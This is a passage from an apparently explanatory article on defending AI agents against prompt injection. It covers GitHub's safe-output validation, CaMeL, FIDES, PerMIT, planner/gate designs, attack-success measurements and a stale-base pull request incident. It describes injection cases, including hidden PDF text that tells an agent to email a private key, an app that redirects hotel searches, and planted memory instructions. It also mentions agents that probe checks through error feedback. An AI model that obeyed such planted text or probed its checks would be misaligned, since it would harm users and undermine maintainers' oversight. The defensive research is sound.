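7. **Execution.** The job calls GitHub's programming interface to make the change.

A request that fails at any of the first six stages must not reach the seventh. The job rejects only that request and continues with the others, except when the failure is an excess over the limit.

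The destination also includes the particular issue or pull request. By default, a request to add a label applies to the item that started the workflow, and the job ignores any other number that the agent supplies. Operators can instead fix one number in the configuration or let the agent choose freely. GitHub wrote these rules into the specification for several kinds of request in September 2026. They address the confused deputy problem much as Hardy's capabilities do, because the workflow's configuration determines which object the privileged program acts on.

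The specification is less clear about lists of permitted repositories. Its security section requires the job to reject every request aimed at another repository if no list exists, but its description of the general list makes an empty list the default and defines that as no restriction. The two passages could lead to opposite implementations. The specification also requires exact names, while GitHub's reference guide mentions wildcard patterns. An operator can avoid both ambiguities by listing each permitted repository by its full name.

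The step that carries out a request can undo an earlier check if its fallback is careless. GitHub handles some requests to close an issue through a newer interface that allows for review. If that interface rejects a request, retrying through the older one would bypass review. Since October 1, the specification has prohibited the job from doing this, except after two error codes that suggest the newer interface is unavailable.

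### Four requests against a limit of three

Suppose the operators set a limit of three new issues per run, and the agent asks for four, one of which names another team's repository. The standard schema for a new issue has no repository field and allows no extra fields, so the request naming the repository fails at the first stage. The other three are within the limit and can go ahead.

If the operators instead use a schema that lets the agent name a repository, all four requests have a valid form, and the count check rejects all four before the job examines any destination. The table compares these cases with two others, assuming that every request with a valid form reaches the later job.

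| What the agent requests | What the job rejects | Issues created |
|---|---|---|
| Four issues in the team's own repository | The limit stage rejects all four. | 0 |
| Four issues, one naming another repository in a field the schema lacks | The schema stage rejects that one. | 3 |
| Four issues, one naming another repository in a permitted field | The limit stage rejects all four. | 0 |
| Three issues, one naming an unlisted repository in a permitted field | Target authorization rejects that one. | 2 |

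If a model makes four requests when the limit is three, GitHub discards all four, because carrying out only some of them could leave the project in an inconsistent state. This also avoids an arbitrary choice about which three to keep. However, one surplus request, whether from a mistake or a prompt injection, can block legitimate ones.

The gateway can prevent some of this because, according to the specification's implementation notes, it also counts requests before recording them. If it rejects the fourth request while the agent is still running, the file contains only three, and all three can pass. The agent can also react, perhaps by combining two issues into one. The later count is still needed in case somebody has altered the file.

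A misbehaving agent can use immediate errors to keep adjusting a request until it passes. This matters little for a published limit on length or number, which the agent could have read anyway. It would matter more for a check that looks for disguised secrets. GitHub's design has the advantage of running the detection job after the agent has exited, so the agent can't try again.

Because the job counts each type separately, a run can still end up half finished. Suppose an agent approves nine pull requests and requests a label and a comment for each, with a limit of ten labels and five comments. The nine labels go through, but none of the comments do, and the maintainers see nine approvals without an explanation. GitHub's reference guide describes a way to make one request depend on another. If each label depends on its comment, the label fails when the comment does. However, the job can't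 undo requests it has already completed.

The limits also apply only within each run. If a hundred bug reports each start a workflow with a limit of three issues, the agents can create 300 issues without any run exceeding its limit. According to GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, the default limits on high-risk operations exist to prevent exponential growth, such as when a workflow's output starts more workflows. A team with a public bug tracker also needs to limit how often strangers can start the workflow.

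### Settings that only the operators can choose

Some values are too important to leave to the agent, even when a schema could restrict them. For example, nobody can merge a draft pull request until someone marks it as ready. If the schema lets the agent set the draft field to true or false, a prompt injection could change it to false, which is a valid value but removes a step that the maintainers rely on.

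GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* treats draft status as a policy, so the job always uses the value in the workflow's configuration, even if the agent requests a different one. The specification's schema for pull requests still contains a draft field for the agent to fill in, so someone who read only the schema would wrongly conclude that the agent controls draft status. Operators also need to check which other requests they have enabled. GitHub offers one that marks a draft as ready for review, and an agent that can use it may be able to reverse the policy with a second request.

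The name of a check run, a pass-or-fail result that appears next to a pull request, also comes from the configuration. If the agent could choose the name, it could publish a passing result that looked like the team's security scan. For code reviews, operators can permit comments but not approvals. GitHub recommends this as the default because comments provide visible feedback without blocking a merge.

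### What narrow fields cost

GitHub acknowledges that an agent may still produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content within configured limits". For example, a misleading bug report could lead an agent to open an issue that blames the wrong component. Every stage would pass a single issue in the right repository with no suspicious links. GitHub suggests monitoring, anomaly detection and periodic review, but these may find the problem only after people have acted on it. Its security model also does not cover covert channels, so it does not rule out hidden information in an acceptable request.

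Operators can limit such content by replacing free text with narrower fields. An agent that can only choose among "bug", "feature" and "question" can't publish a false explanation, but it also can't explain that a report describes two bugs or that the reporter has misunderstood the documentation. The maintainer then has to read the whole report, which the agent was supposed to make unnecessary. Free text is most useful in unusual cases, which designers are least likely to have anticipated.

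Even a narrow field such as a label can have serious effects, because some projects use labels to start other workflows. Adding a single label may set off a release or give a job access to secrets. GitHub lets operators list permitted labels and block patterns, such as every label that begins with a certain character, and blocks take priority. It recommends blocking for repositories with too many labels for a complete list of permitted ones to be practical. However, like the sandbox denylist in Antigravity, a pattern covers only the dangers that somebody thought of. For an agent that sorts bug reports, a short list of permitted labels is usually manageable and much safer.

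A reasonable compromise is to use narrow fields for anything a program will act on and free text only for what a person will read. For example, operators can require GitHub's label requests to include a label name, a confidence value of high, medium or low, and a written rationale. The rationale may be misleading, but the program that applies the label doesn't have to interpret it.

### The planner and worker design

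Bhattarai and Vu propose a similar arrangement, called Trinity, for agents that assist with scientific research. A planner with few privileges reads documents, web pages and emails and proposes actions. A worker with more privileges carries out the approved ones and never reads the original documents, only summaries or extracted fields with labels that record where they came from. (In some other designs, the planner is the trusted part and never sees untrusted text, so the name alone tells you little about a component's privileges.)

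A gate that contains no language model sits between the two. Bhattarai and Vu call its rules a finite action calculus, written (A, T, P, σ). A is a finite set of action types, such as retrieving a document or sending an email. T defines the kinds of value each action accepts, and P contains the policy rules. The function σ takes a proposed action, its values and the context, and returns "allow" or "deny". In one of their examples, hidden text in a PDF tells the agent to email a private key to an attacker. The planner may well propose the email, but the gate denies it because the key is labelled confidential and nobody has approved its release.

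Bhattarai and Vu state a theorem that no sequence of model outputs can cause a denied action if the gate is correct and every action passes through it. This is nearly true by definition, since a correct gate is one that stops denied actions. The theorem is still useful because it identifies what a team has to get right, namely the parser, the policy engine, the labeling and the adapters that call the tools. It gives no reason to think a particular policy is good.

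GitHub's agent corresponds to Trinity's planner, and GitHub's privileged job combines the roles of Trinity's gate and worker. The main difference is that GitHub waits for the agent to finish and then processes all its requests together, whereas Trinity's gate decides on each action as the planner proposes it. A research assistant needs these decisions during its run because the contents of one paper may determine which paper it has to retrieve next. GitHub's agent can already read what it needs, so GitHub can delay the agent's writes until it finishes.

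Trinity's gate can also base its decisions on what the agent has read. One of its sample rules requires a user's confirmation for access to confidential material if the most recent input was untrusted. Taken literally, this rule no longer applies if the agent reads a hostile web page and then a trusted document, even though the hostile text is still in the model's context. Biba's low-water mark policy doesn't have this problem, because the program's level stays low until it starts over.

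The worker's inputs are another weak point. If the planner has read hostile text, its summary may repeat the hostile instructions, and labeling the summary doesn't remove them. That does little harm if the worker is a conventional program that copies values into fixed fields, but if the worker is a model, the summary could still influence which permitted action it chooses. Bhattarai and Vu accept imperfect processing of untrusted documents and rely on the gate to stop forbidden actions.

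They also address the objection that a finite set of actions is too restrictive for practical work. They answer that operators can add any legitimate action they need, as long as they never add unlimited execution. This is reasonable, but their own example includes an email with a free-text body, so the agent can write practically anything in an email even though the number of action types is finite. Some of the usefulness regained by adding actions therefore comes with a renewed risk of harmful content in permitted requests.

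A team has to measure how much usefulness it would lose. Bhattarai and Vu propose that a gate should wrongly block fewer than 5 percent of legitimate actions and reduce the rate of successful tasks by less than 10 percent. They also propose that a typical authorization decision should take under 50 milliseconds, which is short compared with the seconds a model often needs to respond. Their paper reports no measurements against these targets. A team can collect its own figures by running the validation on past requests without executing them and counting how many good requests it rejects. GitHub's staged mode, which previews requests without carrying them out, makes this fairly easy.

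## When another model reads the output

A model's output often goes to another model, which interprets the text, whereas GitHub's privileged job can post a comment without interpreting it. A second agent may plan its work from the first agent's summary of a bug report, or a new run may start by reading notes from an earlier run. The output then becomes part of the input that determines what the receiving model does, so a sentence that would do nothing in a database field can work as an instruction.

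### Why a model can't simply inspect the text

*Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) compares a model reading another model's output with an operating system passing messages between programs. On Android, the kernel checks who sent a message, which service should receive it, what operation it requests and how large it is. It then delivers the contents without interpreting them, so nothing in the contents can change its decision. If the message has typed fields, a program can also compare their values with a fixed policy and get a definite yes or no.

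When a model vets messages in natural language, the messages themselves can change its verdict. Wang and colleagues give the example of a hotel app that returns a list of hotels in Osaka and adds, in parentheses, that the user prefers Osaka for all future searches. This could be a helpful remark or an instruction somebody planted to redirect later bookings, and its form doesn't show which. A filter strict enough to reject it would also reject a lot of ordinary explanation.

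Wang and colleagues showed that a malicious app in ChatGPT Apps, where third-party apps share one conversation, could add text that changed what ChatGPT sent to other apps. When the user later asked for hotels in Tokyo, ChatGPT sent an honest app a search for Osaka. All six ChatGPT models they tested followed instructions added this way. Two undocumented settings made the attack worse by hiding the added text from the user and giving it the priority of a system instruction. The researchers told OpenAI, but the settings still worked when they wrote the paper. They recommend a separate context for each app, but something would still have to check what each app sends back, and a model doing that check would probably, but not certainly, judge correctly.

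Better training lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding environments. Attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. If every attempt had been an independent 4.7 percent chance, at least one of a hundred would have succeeded about 99 percent of the time, so the model evidently resisted some attacks quite consistently. Even so, repeated attempts made success much more likely, as they would on a public bug tracker.

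### A planner that never reads the data

The dual-model design keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. Simon Willison proposed it in April 2023. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes the design and a flaw that other researchers later found in it. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can use tools. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no tools and can return only restricted results. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, runs the tools and carries results between the two models.

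The orchestrator passes these results by reference, which means that it gives the privileged model the name of a stored value instead of the value itself. Suppose a maintainer asks an assistant to email the person who filed bug report 412 and say that the fix is in version 2.4:

1. The privileged model asks for the reporter's email address.
2. The orchestrator gives the report to the quarantined model, which finds an address.
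3. The orchestrator stores the address as $ADDRESS and tells the privileged model only that name.
4. The privileged model requests an email to $ADDRESS.
5. The orchestrator replaces the name with the stored address and sends the email.

The privileged model never reads the report, so instructions hidden there can't add a step to its plan. But they can make the quarantined model return the wrong address, and the plan then runs as written and sends the email to an attacker. This does little harm if the email contains only a version number, but it would matter if the maintainer had asked the assistant to send a confidential document. The design protects the control flow, or the choice of steps, but leaves the data flow open to manipulation.

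*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes related designs that limit this influence to different degrees. In one, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to a manager, a hostile calendar entry can't add another call, but it can change the body of the email. Another design gives each file to a separate model, which answers only whether the file is an invoice. A hostile file can cause its own model to misclassify it as an invoice, but it can't affect how the other files are classified, and its author could have achieved the same result by submitting a real invoice.

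### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, adds protection for the data flow. Debenedetti and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python, before any component reads untrusted data. For the request about report 412, the program might look like this:

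```
report  = get_report(412)
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the reporter's email address",
                                report, type=EmailAddress)
send_email(recipient=address, body="The fix is in version 2.4.")
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and who may read it. The report comes from a public tracker, so the interpreter marks it as untrusted. The address is also marked untrusted because the quarantined model derived it from the report. The body of the email comes from the maintainer's request, so it stays trusted. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the policy allows email only to trusted recipients, the interpreter prompts the maintainer to approve the address.

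Willison points out that CaMeL also has a privacy benefit. Reading a document is usually easier than planning, so the quarantined model can be a small one on the user's own computer. The company that provides the privileged model then never receives the user's documents.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security tests for agents that use tools. According to Narisetty and colleagues, who tabulate the published results, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. The threat model doesn't cover attacks that affect only text, so a misleading summary caused by a hostile document would not count as a successful attack.

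Later tests suggest that CaMeL reduces usefulness more than earlier tests indicated. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark, AgentDyn, on which CaMeL completed none of the tasks. This is probably because AgentDyn's tasks are dynamic and run automatically, while CaMeL plans before seeing the data and may need a person's approval. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. If the policies are too strict, users get so many approval requests that they start agreeing to all of them.

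A cruder way to track sources applies Biba's low-water mark policy to the whole conversation. Once a tool returns untrusted data, the agent loses every tool reserved for trusted conversations. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that mostly avoids this loss. FIDES stores a tool result in a variable only if showing it to the planner would make the conversation less trusted or more confidential. A file written by a maintainer can therefore stay visible to the planner, while a stranger's bug report goes into a variable.

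If the planner needs to know something about a hidden value, FIDES can have a quarantined model inspect it and answer in a fixed format, using constrained generation. The guarantee still depends on each source starting with the right label. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled sources as trusted.

### Five categories or a summary

A privileged model sometimes needs information from the untrusted data to choose its next step. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes letting some information through if its data type cannot hold instructions. The agent's designer chooses types from a curated list, and the quarantined model may return values of those types but never free text. Longer results can stay in opaque variables, as in Willison's design.

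Suppose the team in the bug-fix example also has a support mailbox. A quarantined model reads each email separately and returns one of five categories, and an ordinary program acts on the answer.

| Category | What the program does | Worst result of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | Adds the email to the bug queue | A maintainer reads something irrelevant. |
| Question | Replies with a link to the documentation | The sender gets a useless reply. |
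| Feature request | Adds the email to a monthly list | An urgent problem waits for weeks. |
| Security report | Alerts the maintainer on call | Somebody wakes up for nothing. |
| Spam | Moves the email to a folder that a person checks daily | A real vulnerability report waits a day. |

A hostile email can determine which of the five rows applies to it, but it can't add a sixth. The team can therefore check whether it could accept each of the five results. If it could, it can reasonably endorse the category and treat it as trusted from then on. The category may still be wrong because of an attack, a mistake or the quarantined model's own aims, but the team has decided that it could tolerate a wrong one.

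The decision would be different if "spam" deleted the email permanently, because a single wrong answer could then destroy a vulnerability report. The team would also want a limit on how many alerts the emails can set off.

Suppose the quarantined model instead returns a summary of up to a hundred words. It could contain a report that a customer can't log in and a claim that the maintainers have already agreed to disable the signature check. A privileged model that reads this could use its tools to act on it, even though the quarantined model has none. The team can't consider the result of every possible summary, so it has no sound basis for endorsing them as a class. Endorsement would also remove the label that might have triggered a later check. The program can still show the summary to a maintainer as untrusted text, or store it in a variable that the privileged model can pass along but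 not read.

Garby and colleagues provide a formal basis for this kind of decision. Their LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. In their main examples, the label is a set that can contain U for untrusted and S for secret. When a program combines two values, the result gets every mark from both:

{U} ∪ {S} = {U, S}.

A model's conversation also has a label, which covers everything the program has sent to the model, and replies inherit that label. To keep the main conversation clean, a program can copy it, ask its question in the copy and discard the copy. A programmer can therefore build the dual-model design from ordinary instructions, and choose a different arrangement for a different task.

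If the support emails are private, each one has the label {U, S}, and so does the category that the quarantined model returns. The program checks that the category is one of the five allowed and then applies an instruction called "endorse", which removes U and leaves {S}. The program can then use the category to choose an action, but it still can't publish the category. An auditor can search the program for "endorse" to find every place where untrusted data becomes trusted.

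The central theorem concerns noninterference, the property that untrusted inputs have no effect on trusted outputs. Because models choose their words partly at random, the theorem compares probabilities. If t is the trusted input, u and u′ are any two untrusted inputs, and o is a trusted output, then roughly

P(o | t, u) = P(o | t, u′).

The equation sets aside differences in whether the program finishes at all. It holds for programs that endorse nothing. For programs that do endorse values, Garby and colleagues prove a second theorem, which shows that relaxing integrity in this way leaves the confidentiality guarantee intact. They checked the proofs in Lean, a computer proof checker, and the proofs cover the same interpreter that calls the model. (They also found that CaMeL's own tracking can leak information through loops and errors.)

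On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent was about as useful as CaMeL run without its policy checks, and it resisted the attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs. That is a good result for a system that keeps its enforcement on, though it covers only one part of the benchmark. The theorem also doesn't establish whether a particular endorsement is wise. If a programmer endorsed the hundred-word summary, the interpreter would accept it.

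### Summaries and long-term memory

Some systems described as "dual-LLM" do let free text cross the boundary. In *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, a quarantined model summarizes every tool result for the privileged model to read. The quarantined model is told to ignore any instructions in the content, describe them neutrally and flag anything suspicious. This may well stop crude attacks, but it depends on the quarantined model doing as it was told after reading text designed to make it do something else.

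The summaries also lose information that the privileged model needs. On a coding benchmark with no attack present, they reduced the share of issues that the agents resolved by 9.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.0). None of the other three defenses caused a detectable reduction in that test. Hagag and colleagues compared the defenses against harmful requests, compromised agents and colluding agents, but not against prompt injection, so the comparison doesn't show how often the summaries stop the attack for which they seem best suited.

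PerMIT, Jiang and colleagues' system, applies a stricter version of the dual-model design to an agent's long-term memory. It trusts what the user types and what somebody has explicitly confirmed. Everything else starts out untrusted, including web pages, files and text the user pastes in. Treating pasted text as untrusted matters because many other designs trust the user's whole message, even if the user copied part of it from a hostile website.

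A quarantined reader searches the untrusted part of the memory. Ordinary software then checks that the reader's answer fits its schema and cites entries that exist in the memory. After this check, the privileged model receives only an opaque handle, which reveals nothing about the content. It receives the same handle if the search found nothing or the check failed, so it can't distinguish these outcomes from a success. A valid citation shows that the cited entry exists, but the entry may still be false.

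Jiang and colleagues trace an attack across two sessions. In the first, the agent searches the web for a user's dentist, and one result contains an instruction to forward the user's saved files to a stranger. The page goes into memory as untrusted text. In the second session, the user asks the agent to email the dentist's number to a relative. The reader looks for the number, and the agent gets a handle, which it puts in the email body. The relative's address passes without a check because the user typed it. The handle triggers a confirmation request that shows the exact text to be sent, its source, and the user's task.

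If the text is the planted instruction, the reviewer can reject it, and no email goes out. If it is the phone number, the reviewer can accept it, and PerMIT makes a new trusted copy for the email tool while the original entry remains untrusted. Jiang and colleagues prove, also in Lean, that hidden memory can influence the privileged model only through what appears in these displays and the decisions that follow.

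The reviewer can be the user or another model. On Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of attacks that lie dormant in memory, the attack success rate ranged from 0 to 10 percent across four models when the gate accepted everything. No attacks succeeded when a model made the decisions. The reviewing models also blocked legitimate content. Across seven agent models, an agent's own model rejected 3 to 14 percent of harmless requests when it acted as the reviewer, while two small Qwen models rejected about 5 to 34 percent. An injection can also target the reviewing model, and Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested attacks that adapt to these reviewers.

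Their endorsements are also broader than a user might expect. Each is limited to an exact value and a particular tool, but not to a purpose or a time. If a user confirms an email address for a harmless message, the agent can later send something sensitive to the same address without asking again.

### Marking untrusted text in the prompt

A developer might hope to avoid this machinery by telling the model which text to distrust. Model providers train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks system messages first, then user messages, then tool results. Untrusted text seems to belong at the lowest level, so the developer might present it as the result of a tool call that never happened.

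Gros and Gleave (2026) tested this idea at FAR.AI, a safety research organization, in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*. Seven models marked mathematics answers as right or wrong, scored answers from 1 to 10, and chose the better of two answers. For every combination of model, task and prompt layout, attacking models ran 18 searches for text that would win undeserved approval. Gros and Gleave then tried the best text from each search on 60 new items.

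The mock tool call made the model easier to attack in 29 of 60 comparisons with ordinary layouts and harder in one, although the researchers had expected it to help. The other 30 comparisons were inconclusive. The largest difference was for GPT-5.4 marking mathematics, where attacks succeeded about 2 percent of the time with a warning in the system message and 63 percent of the time with similar warnings and a mock tool call.

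Gros and Gleave suggest that models learn to believe tool results because search engines and calculators are usually right. A model may give little weight to instructions in a tool result but a lot to its factual claims, and many of the successful attacks were just claims that somebody had already verified the answer. The experiment used default settings, and some of the models were small. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned more, the success rate of the same attacks on mathematics fell from 97 to 27 percent. Newer models may also do better. But developers who rely on such a layout should test it on the model they use, since the obvious choice so often made things worse.

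### Attackers who adapt to the defense

Defenses that train the model or filter its text have a poor record against attackers who know about them. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study of twelve such defenses. The developers had originally reported attack success near zero for most of them, but adaptive attacks raised it above 90 percent for most. Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have also tested CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems mainly on fixed sets of attacks.

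In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test of Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. An ordinary program does the checking, but a model writes the permissions and can widen them after reading tool results. Narisetty and colleagues targeted that model by disguising the harmful action as a necessary and approved step. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

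| | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the attack, but the attack may have been weak. Its polite disguise probably made the agent less likely to obey, and on one of the three groups of tasks no attack succeeded even without a defense. With Progent, the agent completed far fewer tasks and made about 15 times as many model calls. LaunchSafe, the company that ran the test, is also building security tools on the same principle. The result is mildly encouraging for checks outside the model, but it provides little evidence about CaMeL or FIDES, which LaunchSafe didn't test, or about an attacker who uses only permitted actions.

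### When the task is to do what the text says

All these designs work best when the untrusted text supplies facts for a plan somebody else made. Some tasks don't allow that separation. If a user asks an assistant to read an email and add any meeting proposed in it to the calendar, the email has to cause an action. In Gros and Gleave's example, a user tells a coding agent to complete the to-do items in a file. The user wants the agent to follow the file's instructions, so a rule against obeying text in files would make the request impossible to fulfill.

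Designers can sometimes reduce the risk. For the calendar, a quarantined model could return only a date, a time and a duration, and an ordinary program could add a tentative event with a standard title. A hostile email could still fill an afternoon with fake meetings, but it couldn't invite anyone or delete anything. CaMeL instead asks the user to approve the action, which works as long as the requests are rare enough for the user to read them. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem in the area, because nobody has a principled account of which such tasks can be made secure.

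Fixing a bug from a stranger's report is a hard case. Suppose the stranger writes in report 412 that the login check rejects valid users on the office network and should skip addresses there. This could be an accurate diagnosis or an attempt to create a way in, and the report is labeled "untrusted" either way. Five categories can't convey enough detail for the agent to write the fix, so it has to read the report and let it influence the code. The team can treat that agent as untrusted for the whole run and keep the publishing credentials away from it, but someone still has to decide whether the login check should change.

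## Handing over code as a diff

A bug fix doesn't fit into a short list of permitted values, so an agent that reads report 412 has to hand over code. Accepting only a diff and applying it to a trusted copy of the project is safer than copying the agent's whole working folder, because every unchanged file then comes from the trusted copy.

### What a diff leaves behind

Git records changes in units called commits and can export each commit as a text file. The file contains the commit message, the author's name, and the path of every changed file. For each changed file, it lists the lines removed and added, with a few unchanged lines around them so that Git can find the right place to apply the change. It also records some changes other than edits to text, such as making a script executable.

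If the agent repairs the login check by changing six lines, its working folder may still hold tens of thousands of files, including installed packages, compiled programs, test results and Git's own settings. A maintainer couldn't review all those files but can easily read a patch containing the six changed lines. The patch never includes Git's settings folder, and it normally includes installed packages only if the agent deliberately adds them.

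A diff also makes it less likely that secrets cross the boundary with the code. GitHub says that tokens and keys on its automation machines usually sit in environment variables and configuration files that every process can read. Someone who copies a whole folder may include one of these files without noticing. A diff contains a secret only if the agent writes it into the proposed change, and a scanner then has far less text to search.

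Sometimes a diff leaves out something the fix needs. If the login check works only because the agent installed a newer library on its own machine, the tests will fail on the receiving side. The team loses some time, but the release would have had the same problem.

### From commits to a pull request

GitHub's Agentic Workflows service turns the agent's work into a pull request in five steps:

1. When the agent finishes, the service exports every commit since the original checkout as a patch.
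2. A separate job with permission to write code makes a fresh checkout and fetches the latest version of the base branch, which is the line of development that the fix is meant to join.
3. The job tests the patch against limits on its size and rules about which files it may change.
4. It applies the patch to a new branch.
5. It pushes the branch to GitHub and opens the pull request.

The agent can suggest a name for the new branch, but the job replaces invalid characters and adds a random suffix, so the agent can't overwrite an existing branch by choosing its name. The operators choose the pull request's base branch and can list others that the agent may use instead.

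GitHub's specification also allows the job to push the new branch to a fork, a separate copy of the repository that belongs to the automation. The job then uses one credential to write the agent's code to the fork and another to open the pull request in the main repository. The first credential doesn't need access to the main repository.

Maintainers may change the project while the agent is working. Git handles this with a three-way merge, which compares the agent's version and the current version with the one both started from. If the agent changed line 40 of a file and a maintainer changed line 200, the merged file contains both changes. If both changed line 40, the changes conflict. According to GitHub, the job then applies the patch to the older version that the agent started from, and the pull request shows the conflict for a person to resolve.

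When the job can't deliver the code, it cancels the run's remaining requests. Otherwise, the reporter could read in a comment that a fix is ready when none exists.

By default, the new pull request doesn't start the project's automated tests because of a general restriction on GitHub's automation tokens. Operators can get around this by supplying another token. The restriction is useful here because the tests would execute the agent's code before anybody had read it, but it leaves maintainers without test results when they begin their review.

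### Size limits and protected files

A patch may change at most 100 files by default. GitHub's pull request guide of May 2026 gave a default size limit of 1,024 KB, but its *Frontmatter Reference*, which lists workflow settings, gave 4,096 KB in November. At about 40 characters a line, the newer limit allows roughly 100,000 lines. It can block a patch if an agent accidentally commits a folder of build products, but it doesn't keep patches small enough to review. A team whose agent fixes small bugs could reasonably set limits of ten files and 50 KB and handle larger changes separately.

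The service also protects certain files, because a small change to one of them can affect much more than the program's own behavior.

| Protected group | Examples | Reason for protecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency files | package.json, go.mod, requirements.txt and lock files | They determine which outside code the project downloads, and some packages run code during installation. |
| Agent instructions | AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, .agents/ | Later agents read them as instructions, so a bad change can influence every future run. |
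| Automation and hooks | .github/, .githooks/, .husky/ | They can start programs automatically, in some cases with access to secrets. |
| Governance files | CODEOWNERS, DESIGN.md | CODEOWNERS determines who has to review a change, and DESIGN.md gives coding agents lasting design guidance. |
| Common documentation | README.md, CONTRIBUTING.md, SECURITY.md | Agents often load these files as background for their work. |
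| Other top-level folders whose names start with a dot | .vscode/, .cursor/, .devcontainer/ | They often configure tools, and a general rule also covers folders that nobody has listed yet. |

This is mostly a denylist, so it has gaps. The May 2026 guide names Python's setup.py and Gradle's build files, for example, but not Makefile, Dockerfile or Rust's Cargo.toml, all of which can determine what runs during a build. Operators can close such gaps with an allowlist. If they permit only the source and test folders, the job rejects a patch that touches any file outside them. The two checks are independent, so a protected file inside a permitted folder stays protected.

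GitHub has changed what happens by default when a patch touches a protected file. In the May guide, the default was "blocked", which makes the request fail. GitHub's *Add request_review protected-files mode for create_pull_request* (2026), merged on May 22, introduced a looser policy, "request-review", and made it the default for new pull requests. The *Frontmatter Reference* still listed it as the default in November. Under this policy, the job opens the pull request with a warning that lists the protected files, then submits a review asking for changes.

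That review can fail, because GitHub doesn't let an account request changes to its own pull request. The job then posts an ordinary comment, which doesn't block a merge. This would be dangerous if the workflow's operator had enabled automatic merging, so the job withholds automatic merging if a patch has triggered the policy or a required review has failed.

The new default is more convenient, since a fix that needs a newer package no longer ends in an error. But it replaces an automatic block with a warning that a busy maintainer may skip. For an agent that reads reports from strangers, "blocked" is still the better setting. A third policy, "fallback-to-issue", pushes the branch but opens an issue instead of a pull request, so a person has to decide whether to proceed. GitHub changed its error messages to recommend this policy instead of allowing all changes to protected files, which operators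 may be tempted to do after a failed run.

### How one changed file became 99

By default, the service now transports code in a Git bundle, a file containing the commits. A bundle preserves information about merges and authors that a patch can lose. GitHub kept generating a patch as well so that the job could still check it against the file rules, but the job built the pull request from the bundle.

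On June 4, 2026, an agent working on github/github, a very busy GitHub repository, changed about 14 lines in one test file. The resulting pull request changed 99 files, adding 7,323 lines and removing 2,263. GitHub's issue 36934 attributes the extra changes to the agent's outdated copy of the repository. The agent had started from a version dated 10:23 UTC. By the time the privileged job ran more than three hours later, the base branch had gained 178 commits that changed 98 files. Both checkouts had downloaded only the 20 most recent commits, so the agent's starting point was missing from the history available to the job.

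The service requires signed commits by default, so the job asks GitHub to create and sign a new commit instead of pushing the agent's commit directly. The request specifies a parent version and lists files to add or delete. In this case, the job specified the current version as the parent but supplied files from the agent's older copy. The new commit therefore restored the old contents of the 98 files that other people had changed in the meantime. It changed 99 files in total, including the agent's own test file.

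Issue 36934 doesn't fully explain how the older files got into the request. It describes comparing the agent's commit with its parent, which should have produced only the test file. But the counts match so closely that there is little doubt where the other files came from.

One of them, a list of exceptions to the project's style rules, accounted for 6,775 of the added lines, because the pull request undid a recent cleanup. Another was CODEOWNERS, which the operators had protected. They had also chosen the "blocked" policy, so the job should have refused the pull request. It didn't, because it applied the rule to the agent's patch, which contained only the test file. The pull request's description also mentioned only that file.

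The agent had done what it was asked, and no attacker was involved. The fault was in the trusted program that handled the agent's output. Isolation and read-only permissions couldn't have prevented it, since that program needs permission to write code.

The job also applied the operators' 100-file limit to the patch instead of the pull request. That mistake made no difference here, because the pull request had 99 files and would have passed. The protected-file rule would have caught the problem if the job had applied it to the pull request.

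GitHub's Copilot agent drafted a fix the same day in pull request 36937, *Prevent stale-base signed replay from synthesizing unrelated changes* (2026). If the agent's commits aren't based on the current version, the revised job moves them onto it. If this causes a conflict, the job stops and explains the problem. Otherwise, it applies the size limits and protected-file rules to the exact list of files it is about to send. A violation ends the attempt, and the job is not allowed to retry with an ordinary unsigned push.

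The job also needs enough history to find the agent's starting point. The first draft downloaded the repository's entire history, which a maintainer rejected as disastrous for large, busy repositories. The revision downloads older commits in growing steps, from 50 to 4,000 at a time, and fetches everything only if that fails. With more history alone, the job would still have combined old files with a new parent.

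Pull request 36937 was still a draft on June 5. The November reference has a setting for full-history downloads, disabled by default, so GitHub evidently kept working on that part. Operators can test their own installation by giving the agent a harmless change to make, adding commits to the base branch while it works, and then counting the files in the pull request.

### Checking the final effect

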